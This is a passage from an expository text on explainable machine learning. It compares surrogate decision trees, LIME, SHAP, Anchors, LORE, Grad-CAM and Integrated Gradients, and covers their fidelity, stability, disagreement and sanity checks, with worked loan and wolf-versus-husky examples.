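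Many of those leaves cover impossible or unseen cases, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training records on one side. This cut the average number of leaves to 33 and hardly changed accuracy, but the pruned tree may no longer match the forest on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests a similar compromise, in which the tree has to match the original model only on plausible inputs.

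On credit data from FICO, the pruned tree had about 16 leaves and the same accuracy as the forest, 69.7%. Rudin's point that a perfect surrogate could replace the black box applies almost literally here, since a lender with such a tree would have little reason to keep the forest. It's less clear that this would work for larger forests. The software that Mairhöfer and colleagues used grows 500 trees by default, and the running time of the exact algorithm increases exponentially with the number of features. For neural networks, Vidal and colleagues consider an exact copy usually infeasible.

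### Errors in rare cases

Rudin objects that readers may not know whether a surrogate is wrong about their own case. This objection is especially serious for small groups, because Trepan's rule for expanding nodes gives them little weight. In the earlier example, if the node containing 5% of applicants has not been expanded when the tree reaches its size limit, the tree stays wrong about 30% of them, but these errors reduce its overall fidelity by only 1.5 percentage points.

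*AtomEx* (2026) clearly measures this effect, although its surrogate is a points table for an image classifier, not a tree. The surrogate for the class "beagle" had a fidelity of 99%. But the classifier labelled only 64 of the 4,158 test images as beagles, so a surrogate that always answered "not a beagle" would have scored about 98.5%. The classifier agreed on only 61% of the images that the points table accepted as beagles. Most of the disagreements were over closely related classes. For beagles and school buses, agreement on rejected images near the classifier's decision boundary was between 51% and 80%, though there were fewer than 20 such images.

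Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, trained a network to predict how many real roots a degree-five polynomial has, then trained a tree on the network's answers. The tree's fidelity was 98.9%, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) was 84.6%, compared with 87.0% for the network. Disagreement on 1.1% of cases could lower ordinary accuracy by at most 1.1 points, so the 2.4-point drop in balanced accuracy probably means that the disagreements were concentrated in a rare class.

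The obvious remedy is to report fidelity separately for different parts of the tree. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, computes the fidelity of each contrastive rule it returns, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. A refused applicant could then learn whether the tree can be trusted for cases like theirs. For rare groups, estimating fidelity still requires finding or generating enough records.

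### Different samples, different trees

Two runs of the same method on the same black box can produce different trees. If two splits near the root are almost equally good, a slightly different sample of invented records can reverse their order, and everything below then changes. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how many records are needed to make the choice repeatable. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the scores of the two splits, $\sigma^2$ the variance of that difference for a single record, and $z$ a constant set by the risk one accepts of choosing differently next time. Then the sample size must satisfy

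$$n > \frac{2 z^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Halving the difference between two splits therefore quadruples the number of records required.

Zhou and colleagues took one random forest trained on simulated data and approximated it with a decision tree 100 times. They got the same five-level tree every time only when they allowed up to a million generated records per node, whereas Trepan's minimum was 1,000. Agreement with the forest averaged about 95% and did not improve significantly with larger samples, so high fidelity does not show that the tree is stable.

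For the depression-screening data, which hold 836 people's answers to 88 questions, the method produced a tree that asks at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. With up to 500,000 invented records per split, 86 of 100 runs gave the same tree. The other 14 would have led to a different questionnaire by chance alone.

This variation is a problem when someone treats the tree as evidence about the forest. If a clinic instead uses the tree in place of the forest, the tree does explain how the clinic reaches its predictions, even if chance helped to shape it, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Their figures understate the total variation, because they kept the forest fixed, and retraining it on new patients could change the tree again.

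Two trees that look different may also divide people into the same groups. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) therefore counts a method as stable if it partitions the inputs the same way after a small change in the training data. Larger trees are harder to stabilise. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) found that more complex structures needed larger samples. The 2026 comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues left stability to future work, so its rankings don't show which of the 12 methods would return the same explanation twice.

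### How much a readable tree can hold

A tree small enough to read may be too small to describe the black box. Zhou and colleagues found that five-level trees left out real structure in the forest's predictions, both in the depression data and in data on criminal reoffending. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18 matched a neural controller's first choice of action in 78.3% of test situations. A random forest with about 190,000 nodes matched it in only 63.3%, so size was not the only limit. The forest probably did worse because it averaged together training labels that were random draws from the controller's probabilities.

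Some recent surrogate trees are not meant for a person to read in full. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. Software can check their properties, but they are hardly easier for a person to read than the network. Rule extraction involves the same trade-off between fidelity and readability. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from language models trained to classify text, and reached at least 90% fidelity with 16 variables on three of six tasks. On film reviews, it took 32 variables to reach 90.2%.

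The available features matter as much as the size. In Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub's experiments, trees trained directly on the polynomials' coefficients had a balanced accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 84.3% for a network. Adding one feature, the number of times the polynomial changes sign between successive turning points, raised the trees' accuracy to 84.2%. The same feature accounted for 97.5% of the total importance in the tree that closely imitated the network. The researchers had to supply this feature because none of their models derived it from the coefficients.

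## One applicant's prediction explained by LIME, SHAP and local rules

Outcome explanation methods start from the record of the applicant who asks for reasons. A tree that imitates the whole model may be wrong about that applicant. Bodria and colleagues tried four of the best-known methods, LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE, on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. All four methods are model-agnostic, so they can explain the same black box.

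One record in the Adult dataset describes a married 35-year-old man with a bachelor's degree, a professional job, a 40-hour week and no capital gains or losses. A model trained with XGBoost, a program that builds ensembles of boosted trees, predicted that he earns more than $50,000 a year. A lender might use such a model to check the income stated on an application, and the applicant might ask for an explanation of the prediction.

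### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME on the assumption that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear near one record. To explain the man's prediction, LIME takes five steps:

1. It writes his record as a row of ones, one per feature, where a 1 means that the feature keeps his value.
2. It makes altered copies, choosing at random how many ones to keep and which, and replaces his values for the other features.
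3. It asks the black box for its output on each copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from his record.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a few features.

In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

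Here $f$ is the probability that the black box returns, $g$ is a linear model from the class $G$, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is its row of ones and zeros. The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite if $g$ has more than $K$ non-zero weights, so the explanation shows at most $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

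The proximity weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at a distance of $\sigma/2$ gets a weight of 0.78, and one at $2\sigma$ gets 0.02. Doubling $\sigma$ raises the second copy's weight to 0.37, so the explanation can change even though the applicant and the model stay the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the record. The linear model's error on the altered copies can reveal this, so a lender should check it before passing on the weights. The method is fast enough for most tabular models. Using 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

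LIME also works on images and on text, where it removes words instead of changing features. In one test, a support vector machine distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. A developer who saw only the accuracy would probably have trusted this classifier, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

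### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea for SHAP from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this prediction and the average one. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The value for feature $i$ is

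$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction makes this an average over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. Suppose a loan model uses only income and payment history, and its predicted chance of repayment is 0.2 when neither is known, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with history alone and 0.9 with both:

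| Order | Income adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| History, then income | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two averages sum to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. For what appears to be the record of the 35-year-old man, SHAP started from an average prediction of 0.18 and divided the rise to 0.79 among the features. Occupation got the largest share, followed by age and relationship.

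Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties at once. Local accuracy means the values and the starting point add up to the prediction. Missingness means an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's value doesn't fall. LIME's explanations are also sums of feature effects, but its weights are chosen by judgement, so the explanations can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

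An exact calculation needs $v$ for every combination of features. With twenty features, as in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants labelled as good or bad risks, there are over a million combinations. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version, therefore estimates the values from a sample, using the same kind of weighted regression as LIME. With $M$ features in total, a copy that keeps $s$ of the applicant's values gets the weight

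$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}.$$

With four features, a copy that keeps one value gets a weight of 0.25, the same as a copy that keeps three, whereas LIME would give the first much less weight than the second. The weight is infinite for $s = 0$ and $s = M$, which forces the values to add up.

The proof of uniqueness takes $v$ as given, but most models can't make a prediction with features missing, so someone has to define $v(S)$. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee first defined it as the model's average output for people who share the known features, which is the conditional version. To simplify the calculation, they also let the software fill in the missing features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey call this the marginal version in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*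 (2026), and point out that the two versions can give different Shapley values when features are correlated.

Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes, all of them live in one postcode, and no other applicants live there. The model approves everyone with a high income and ignores the postcode. An approved applicant's output is 1 and the average is 0.5, so there is a difference of 0.5 to explain. The marginal version attributes all of it to income. In the conditional version, knowing the postcode reveals the income, so each feature gets 0.25, which wrongly suggests to the applicant that the postcode affected the decision. The marginal version avoids this error, but it queries the model about people who don't exist, such as high earners outside that postcode.

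### Anchors and LORE

Anchors and LORE return rules. An anchor is a set of conditions under which changing the other features rarely changes the prediction. Its precision is the share of such altered records that keep the same label, and its coverage is the share of all records that meet the conditions. The user sets a minimum precision. Anchors starts with short rules and adds conditions, keeping several of the best candidates at each stage. Testing every candidate thoroughly would take too many queries, so Anchors uses a bandit algorithm to direct further tests towards the candidates that look promising.

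For the man in the Adult dataset, Anchors returned a rule with five conditions: at least a bachelor's degree, one of a few occupations, more than 20 hours of work a week, being a husband, and an age from 35 to 41. The rule had a precision of 0.96 but a coverage of only 0.01, so it is reliable for the few people it describes and gives no information about anyone else.

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, put more effort into choosing the neighbours. LORE starts with many copies of the record and uses a genetic algorithm to change them over ten generations. In each generation it keeps the fittest copies, swaps values between some of them and replaces other values at random. It does this twice, once for neighbours with the same label as the applicant and once for neighbours with the opposite label. With $d$ as a distance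 between 0 and 1, the fitness of a neighbour $z$ in the first group is

$$\text{fitness}(z) = I_{b(z)=b(x)} + (1 - d(x,z)) - I_{z=x},$$

where each $I$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises exact copies. The second group uses the same formula with $b(z) \neq b(x)$. This produces many neighbours close to the boundary between the two labels, where LIME's random copies may be sparse.

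LORE then trains a decision tree on these neighbours and turns the applicant's path through the tree into a rule. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan, and the path gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny". LORE also searches the tree for the paths to "grant" on which the applicant fails the fewest conditions. Two paths require only one change each, an income above 900 or a different job, so LORE returns both as counterfactual rules.

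In the original tests on German Credit, the local trees had a fidelity of 0.988 on the invented neighbours, compared with 0.571 for a single tree fitted to all the test applicants. But they matched the black box's answer for only 92.5% of the applicants they were explaining. In the other 7.5% of cases, LORE explained a decision that the black box had not made. The software can compare the two answers and withhold the explanation if they differ.

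LORE's rule for the man in Adult is less convincing than the one in the loan example. It requires more than a sixth-grade education, a capital gain of at most 20,000, a capital loss of at most 1,306, and codes for race and type of employer within certain limits. Most people probably meet several of these conditions, and "race above 0.86" is unreadable without the list of codes. According to LORE's output, a capital loss of at least 436 would also reverse the prediction, but its rule still predicts a high income for a loss of 1,000. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), also by LORE's inventors, describes LIME's explanations as harder to follow than rules. That seems right for the clerk but doubtful for this man.

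### An early benchmark

Bodria and colleagues published a numerical comparison of the four methods in 2021. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost and CatBoost (another program for boosted trees) on Adult and German Credit. Each cell below gives the results on German Credit for the three models in that order:

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.984 / 0.999 / 0.979 | 0.910 / 0.821 / 0.670 | 0.730 / 0.802 / 0.620 | 0.983 / 0.982 / 0.981 |
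| Faithfulness | 0.23 / 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.19 / 0.44 / 0.43 | – | – |
| Instability | 19 / 26 / 2 | 19 / 38 / 16 | 101 / 121 / 124 | 622 / 726 / 757 |
| Seconds | 0.007 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.0008 / 0.002 / 0.002 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 4 / 6 |

SHAP's low fidelity is hard to interpret. SHAP doesn't train a surrogate, so Bodria and colleagues trained a classifier on the sum of each record's SHAP values and measured how often it agreed with the black box. Exact SHAP values add up to the model's output by definition, so the disagreement probably comes from approximating those values or from the extra classifier.

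Faithfulness here is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the importance an explanation gives to features and the drop in the model's performance when those features are removed. With XGBoost, SHAP scored much higher than LIME on German Credit and on Adult (0.36 against 0.03). LIME's small lead with logistic regression means little, because the standard deviations were about 0.6 and there were only 50 test records. The measure may also favour SHAP, because SHAP defines importance by leaving features out.

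Instability is the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the record, among similar records. Bodria and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was remarkably stable. On Adult, SHAP was the most stable of the four with every model, but on German Credit LIME was at least as stable. The very high figures for LORE should be treated with caution, because the measure depends on the explanation's units, and rule thresholds have different units from weights.

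These results are mainly of historical interest because they describe the software of 2021, with its settings at the time, on two old datasets. The difference in speed has a more lasting cause, which is that LORE has to evolve a new population of neighbours for every applicant.

### How often the methods disagree

The benchmark doesn't show whether two methods name the same features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest,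 in what order and with what sign.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two measures compare the order of a set of features chosen by the user, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order.

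The study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, which use the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. On a neural network trained on criminal justice data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several of the people tested. The better feature agreement scores are weak evidence that the methods agree, because two random lists of five features out of seven share 71% of their entries on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because its twenty features can be ordered in many more ways. It was stronger still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

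In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues had chosen the case with the highest rank correlation, yet participants judged in 68% of their answers that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They often chose Kernel SHAP because of its theory or its popularity for tabular data, or picked whichever explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two would measure fidelity or something similar. The numbers are small, but choosing by intuition is worrying because people often want an explanation to find out where the model departs from their intuition.

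### Why the methods disagree

LIME and SHAP can give different answers even when they use the same outputs. Take the loan model with outputs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and suppose LIME fits its linear model to these four cases once each. The full application has a weight of 1, and the weight falls as features are removed:

| Method | Weight with one feature removed | Weight with both removed | Income | History |
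|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | – | – | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| LIME, wide neighbourhood | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, LIME's numbers approach 0.5 and 0.4, the amounts by which the prediction would fall if the lender removed one feature or the other from the full application. SHAP also counts the case where nothing else is known, in which each feature adds less. With more features, the two methods can even rank them differently.

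A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline. In a linear model, multiplying weight by value gives missed payments a contribution of zero for an applicant who has never missed one. SHAP compares that person with the average applicant. If each missed payment lowers the score by 10 points and the average applicant has missed two, SHAP gives missed payments a contribution of +20 points.

Some methods also use only one order of features, and the order can affect how much each feature contributes. Bodria and colleagues used both Shapley values and a "breakdown" plot, which adds features one after another, to explain XGBoost's prediction that a 35-year-old earned more than 50,000. Sex raised the prediction according to the Shapley values but lowered it in the breakdown plot. In the loan example, income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second.

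### An impossibility theorem

Applicants may want to know whether a higher income would help them, and a positive SHAP value for income seems to suggest that it would. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers every feature attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus its average over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

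$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,[f(X)].$$

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

The theorem has two further conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include some values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second condition, but linear models don't.

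Now take any test that looks only at the attributions and decides between two behaviours near the applicant, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income". Let specificity be its guaranteed chance of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity its guaranteed chance of recognising the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already achieves this limit, with 0.5 for both.

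Suppose two models use income as their only feature. Both give an applicant with an income of 30,000 a repayment probability of 0.6, and both average 0.4 over all applicants. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.2 to income in each model. But near 30,000, one model's output may rise with income while the other's falls, as long as their outputs elsewhere keep both averages at 0.4. The attribution combines a model's behaviour near the applicant with its behaviour far away, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

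This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and in which direction to change the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better, but they failed in many cases. No method clearly beat guessing on images.

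They recommend testing the question directly on the model instead. A lender who wants to know whether a higher income would help can change the income on the form and run the model again. A harder question is whether any small change to ten features would noticeably affect the output. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the output can't change too abruptly. At the speed that Ribeiro and colleagues reported for their forest, this would take about 12 seconds. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method doesn't extend to every pixel of a photograph.

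### Different questions

Sarpong and Commey defend the methods by arguing that each is suited to a different question. They identify five choices behind an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the prediction is compared with, what path the method follows between the two, which altered records count as near, and what quantity a method passes back through a network. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct until someone has stated these choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

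Krishna and colleagues' results partly support this. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the feature's value. But methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. One would expect this if the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, and the second how much the feature contributed relative to a baseline.

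The defence works well for the loan example, where 0.40 and 0.48 are both correct answers. It doesn't help when LIME gives two answers because it drew two different random samples, or when someone uses SHAP to answer a question about changes to the application. Sarpong and Commey also cite the impossibility theorem as proof that methods must disagree, but the theorem is about how little one can infer from a single method's output. A refused applicant rarely gets to choose the question, so the lender would have to choose it and explain the choice in plain language, for example by stating that it compared the applicant with the average applicant.

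*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the black box itself so that explanation methods agree about it. A lender would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations. But agreement would be weak evidence that the explanations are right, because the model was trained to produce it. A model's owner can also manipulate the explanations that LIME, SHAP and similar methods produce.

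## Heatmaps for an image classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried LIME on photographs to test whether explanations help people notice that a model is bad. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but has no real connection to it.

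The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, of which eight were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which pick out the patches that count most towards the prediction, and answered again:

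| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped a lot, but the task was fairly easy. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow, probably because they could guess it from the two errors. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. At least one of the three students who still trusted the model had noticed the snow, since only two students failed to mention it in the end.

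LIME has to query the network many times, and explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes. Other methods compute a heatmap from the network's internals, often in one forward and one backward pass.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns may be parts of objects, and the grid is coarse, for example 14 by 14. Later layers usually mix all the positions, which makes it hard to trace a prediction to a place in the picture.

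Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced those later layers with two simple steps. The network averages each feature map over all $Z$ positions, then multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w^c_k$ is its weight for class $c$, the score for the class is

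$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the class activation map, which software then enlarges to the size of the picture. Suppose a network has only two feature maps with four positions each. One map responds to snow and has a weight of 3 for "wolf", and the other responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 1:

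| Position | Snow | Ears | Heatmap for "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The score is 6.5, and 24 of the heatmap's 26 points are at the bottom, where the snow is.

This method requires a network with a particular structure, so the owner of any other network has to modify and retrain it. Most of the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues modified lost one or two percentage points of accuracy. AlexNet's error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. The heatmap then explains the retrained network, which may not use the same features as the original.

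Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to avoid retraining. Their method has four steps:

1. It runs the picture through the network and records the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. It takes the score $y^c$ of one class and computes its gradient, meaning how much the score would change with a small change in each value of each map.
3. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives the map a weight.
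4. It adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, so that only regions that count towards the class remain.

In symbols,

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Bigr),$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the wolf example, raising one value in the snow map by 1 raises the score by 3/4, and for the ear map the figure is 1/4. The ratio is still three to one, so Grad-CAM gives the same pattern as class activation mapping. In networks with more complicated later layers, the weights are only an approximation.

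The researchers also found a shortcut they had not planted. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right on the final test. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, a retrained network got 90% right on a more balanced test set. The heatmap showed only that the face mattered, which could have been because of age or expression. The researchers needed the composition of the data and the errors on female doctors and male nurses to identify gender as the problem.

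A heatmap that highlights an object is also weak evidence that the network has recognised it. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog so that the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" still located both animals, although the network gave these classes almost no probability. The researchers count this as robustness, but someone who saw only the "cat" heatmap would misjudge the network's prediction.

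### Integrated Gradients

Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse. A gradient with respect to the pixels gives finer detail, but it can miss features that matter. Suppose the score for "wolf" rises from 0 to 1 as the amount of snow goes from 0 to 1, and any further snow leaves the score at 1. In a picture where the amount of snow is 2, a little more or less snow doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the snow produced the whole score.

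Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by comparing the picture with a baseline, usually a completely black image. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the picture $x$ and accumulates the gradients on the way. The attribution to pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

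where $F$ is the network's output for the class. In the snow example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy two axioms:

- **Sensitivity:** if the picture and the baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this, as the snow example shows.
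- **Implementation invariance:** if two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions must be identical. DeepLIFT violates this.

Integrated Gradients attributions, like SHAP values, add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, but the two methods can divide that difference differently. If the output is the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients attributes everything to the first feature, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but justify the straight path with a uniqueness proof. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original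 uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

None of these axioms determines the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so if a classifier recognised huskies by their black collars, the collars would get no attribution.

### Place in the classification

Guidotti and colleagues treat class activation maps (CAM) and Grad-CAM heatmaps as saliency masks that explain single outcomes of deep networks. Both methods are model-specific because CAM needs a particular architecture and Grad-CAM needs access to intermediate layers. LIME can explain the same image's classification without either. A hospital that sends scans to a vendor's server and receives only a diagnosis can't compute a Grad-CAM heatmap unless the vendor cooperates.

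Integrated Gradients, which the survey lists under inspection, is harder to classify. Its result depends only on the network's outputs, a property called implementation invariance, so someone without access to the internals could in theory estimate the gradients by changing one pixel at a time. For a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels and 20 points on the path, this would take about 200,000 queries. In practice, the method also needs access to the internals.

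### Sanity checks

A heatmap that covers the animal looks convincing whether or not it reflects what the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures very similar to some heatmaps. The paper proposes two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The other shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

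| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradients, Grad-CAM | Pass: the heatmaps change substantially |
| Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | Fail: the heatmaps stay almost the same with random weights |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Mixed: the signs change, but the object remains visible |

Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the Grad-CAM heatmap. In an earlier experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 online workers compared heatmaps from two networks that had made the same correct predictions. They rated the more accurate network as more reliable, even when the heatmaps came from Guided Backprop alone. This result is surprising if Guided Backprop ignores what a network has learned, but the two networks had different architectures, and the workers may have responded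 to that difference.

Three replies criticised the way the tests were set up. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, answered an earlier workshop version, which had reported that Integrated Gradients hardly changed on pictures of handwritten digits. About 80% of such a picture is black, and any network gives those pixels zero attribution when the baseline is black, which pushes the rank correlation close to 1. Leaving out the black pixels reduced the correlation to about 0.4, roughly the value one gets after multiplying the same picture by two sets of random numbers. Keeping the signs of the attributions reduced it to zero. But people look at the heatmaps rather than the correlations, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers need to study how viewers interpret them.

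Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to testing on pictures of digits. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a heatmap may highlight it even when the network is random. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to one group of classes. Guided Backprop passed the sanity check because it highlighted only the espresso with the trained network but both objects with a random one.

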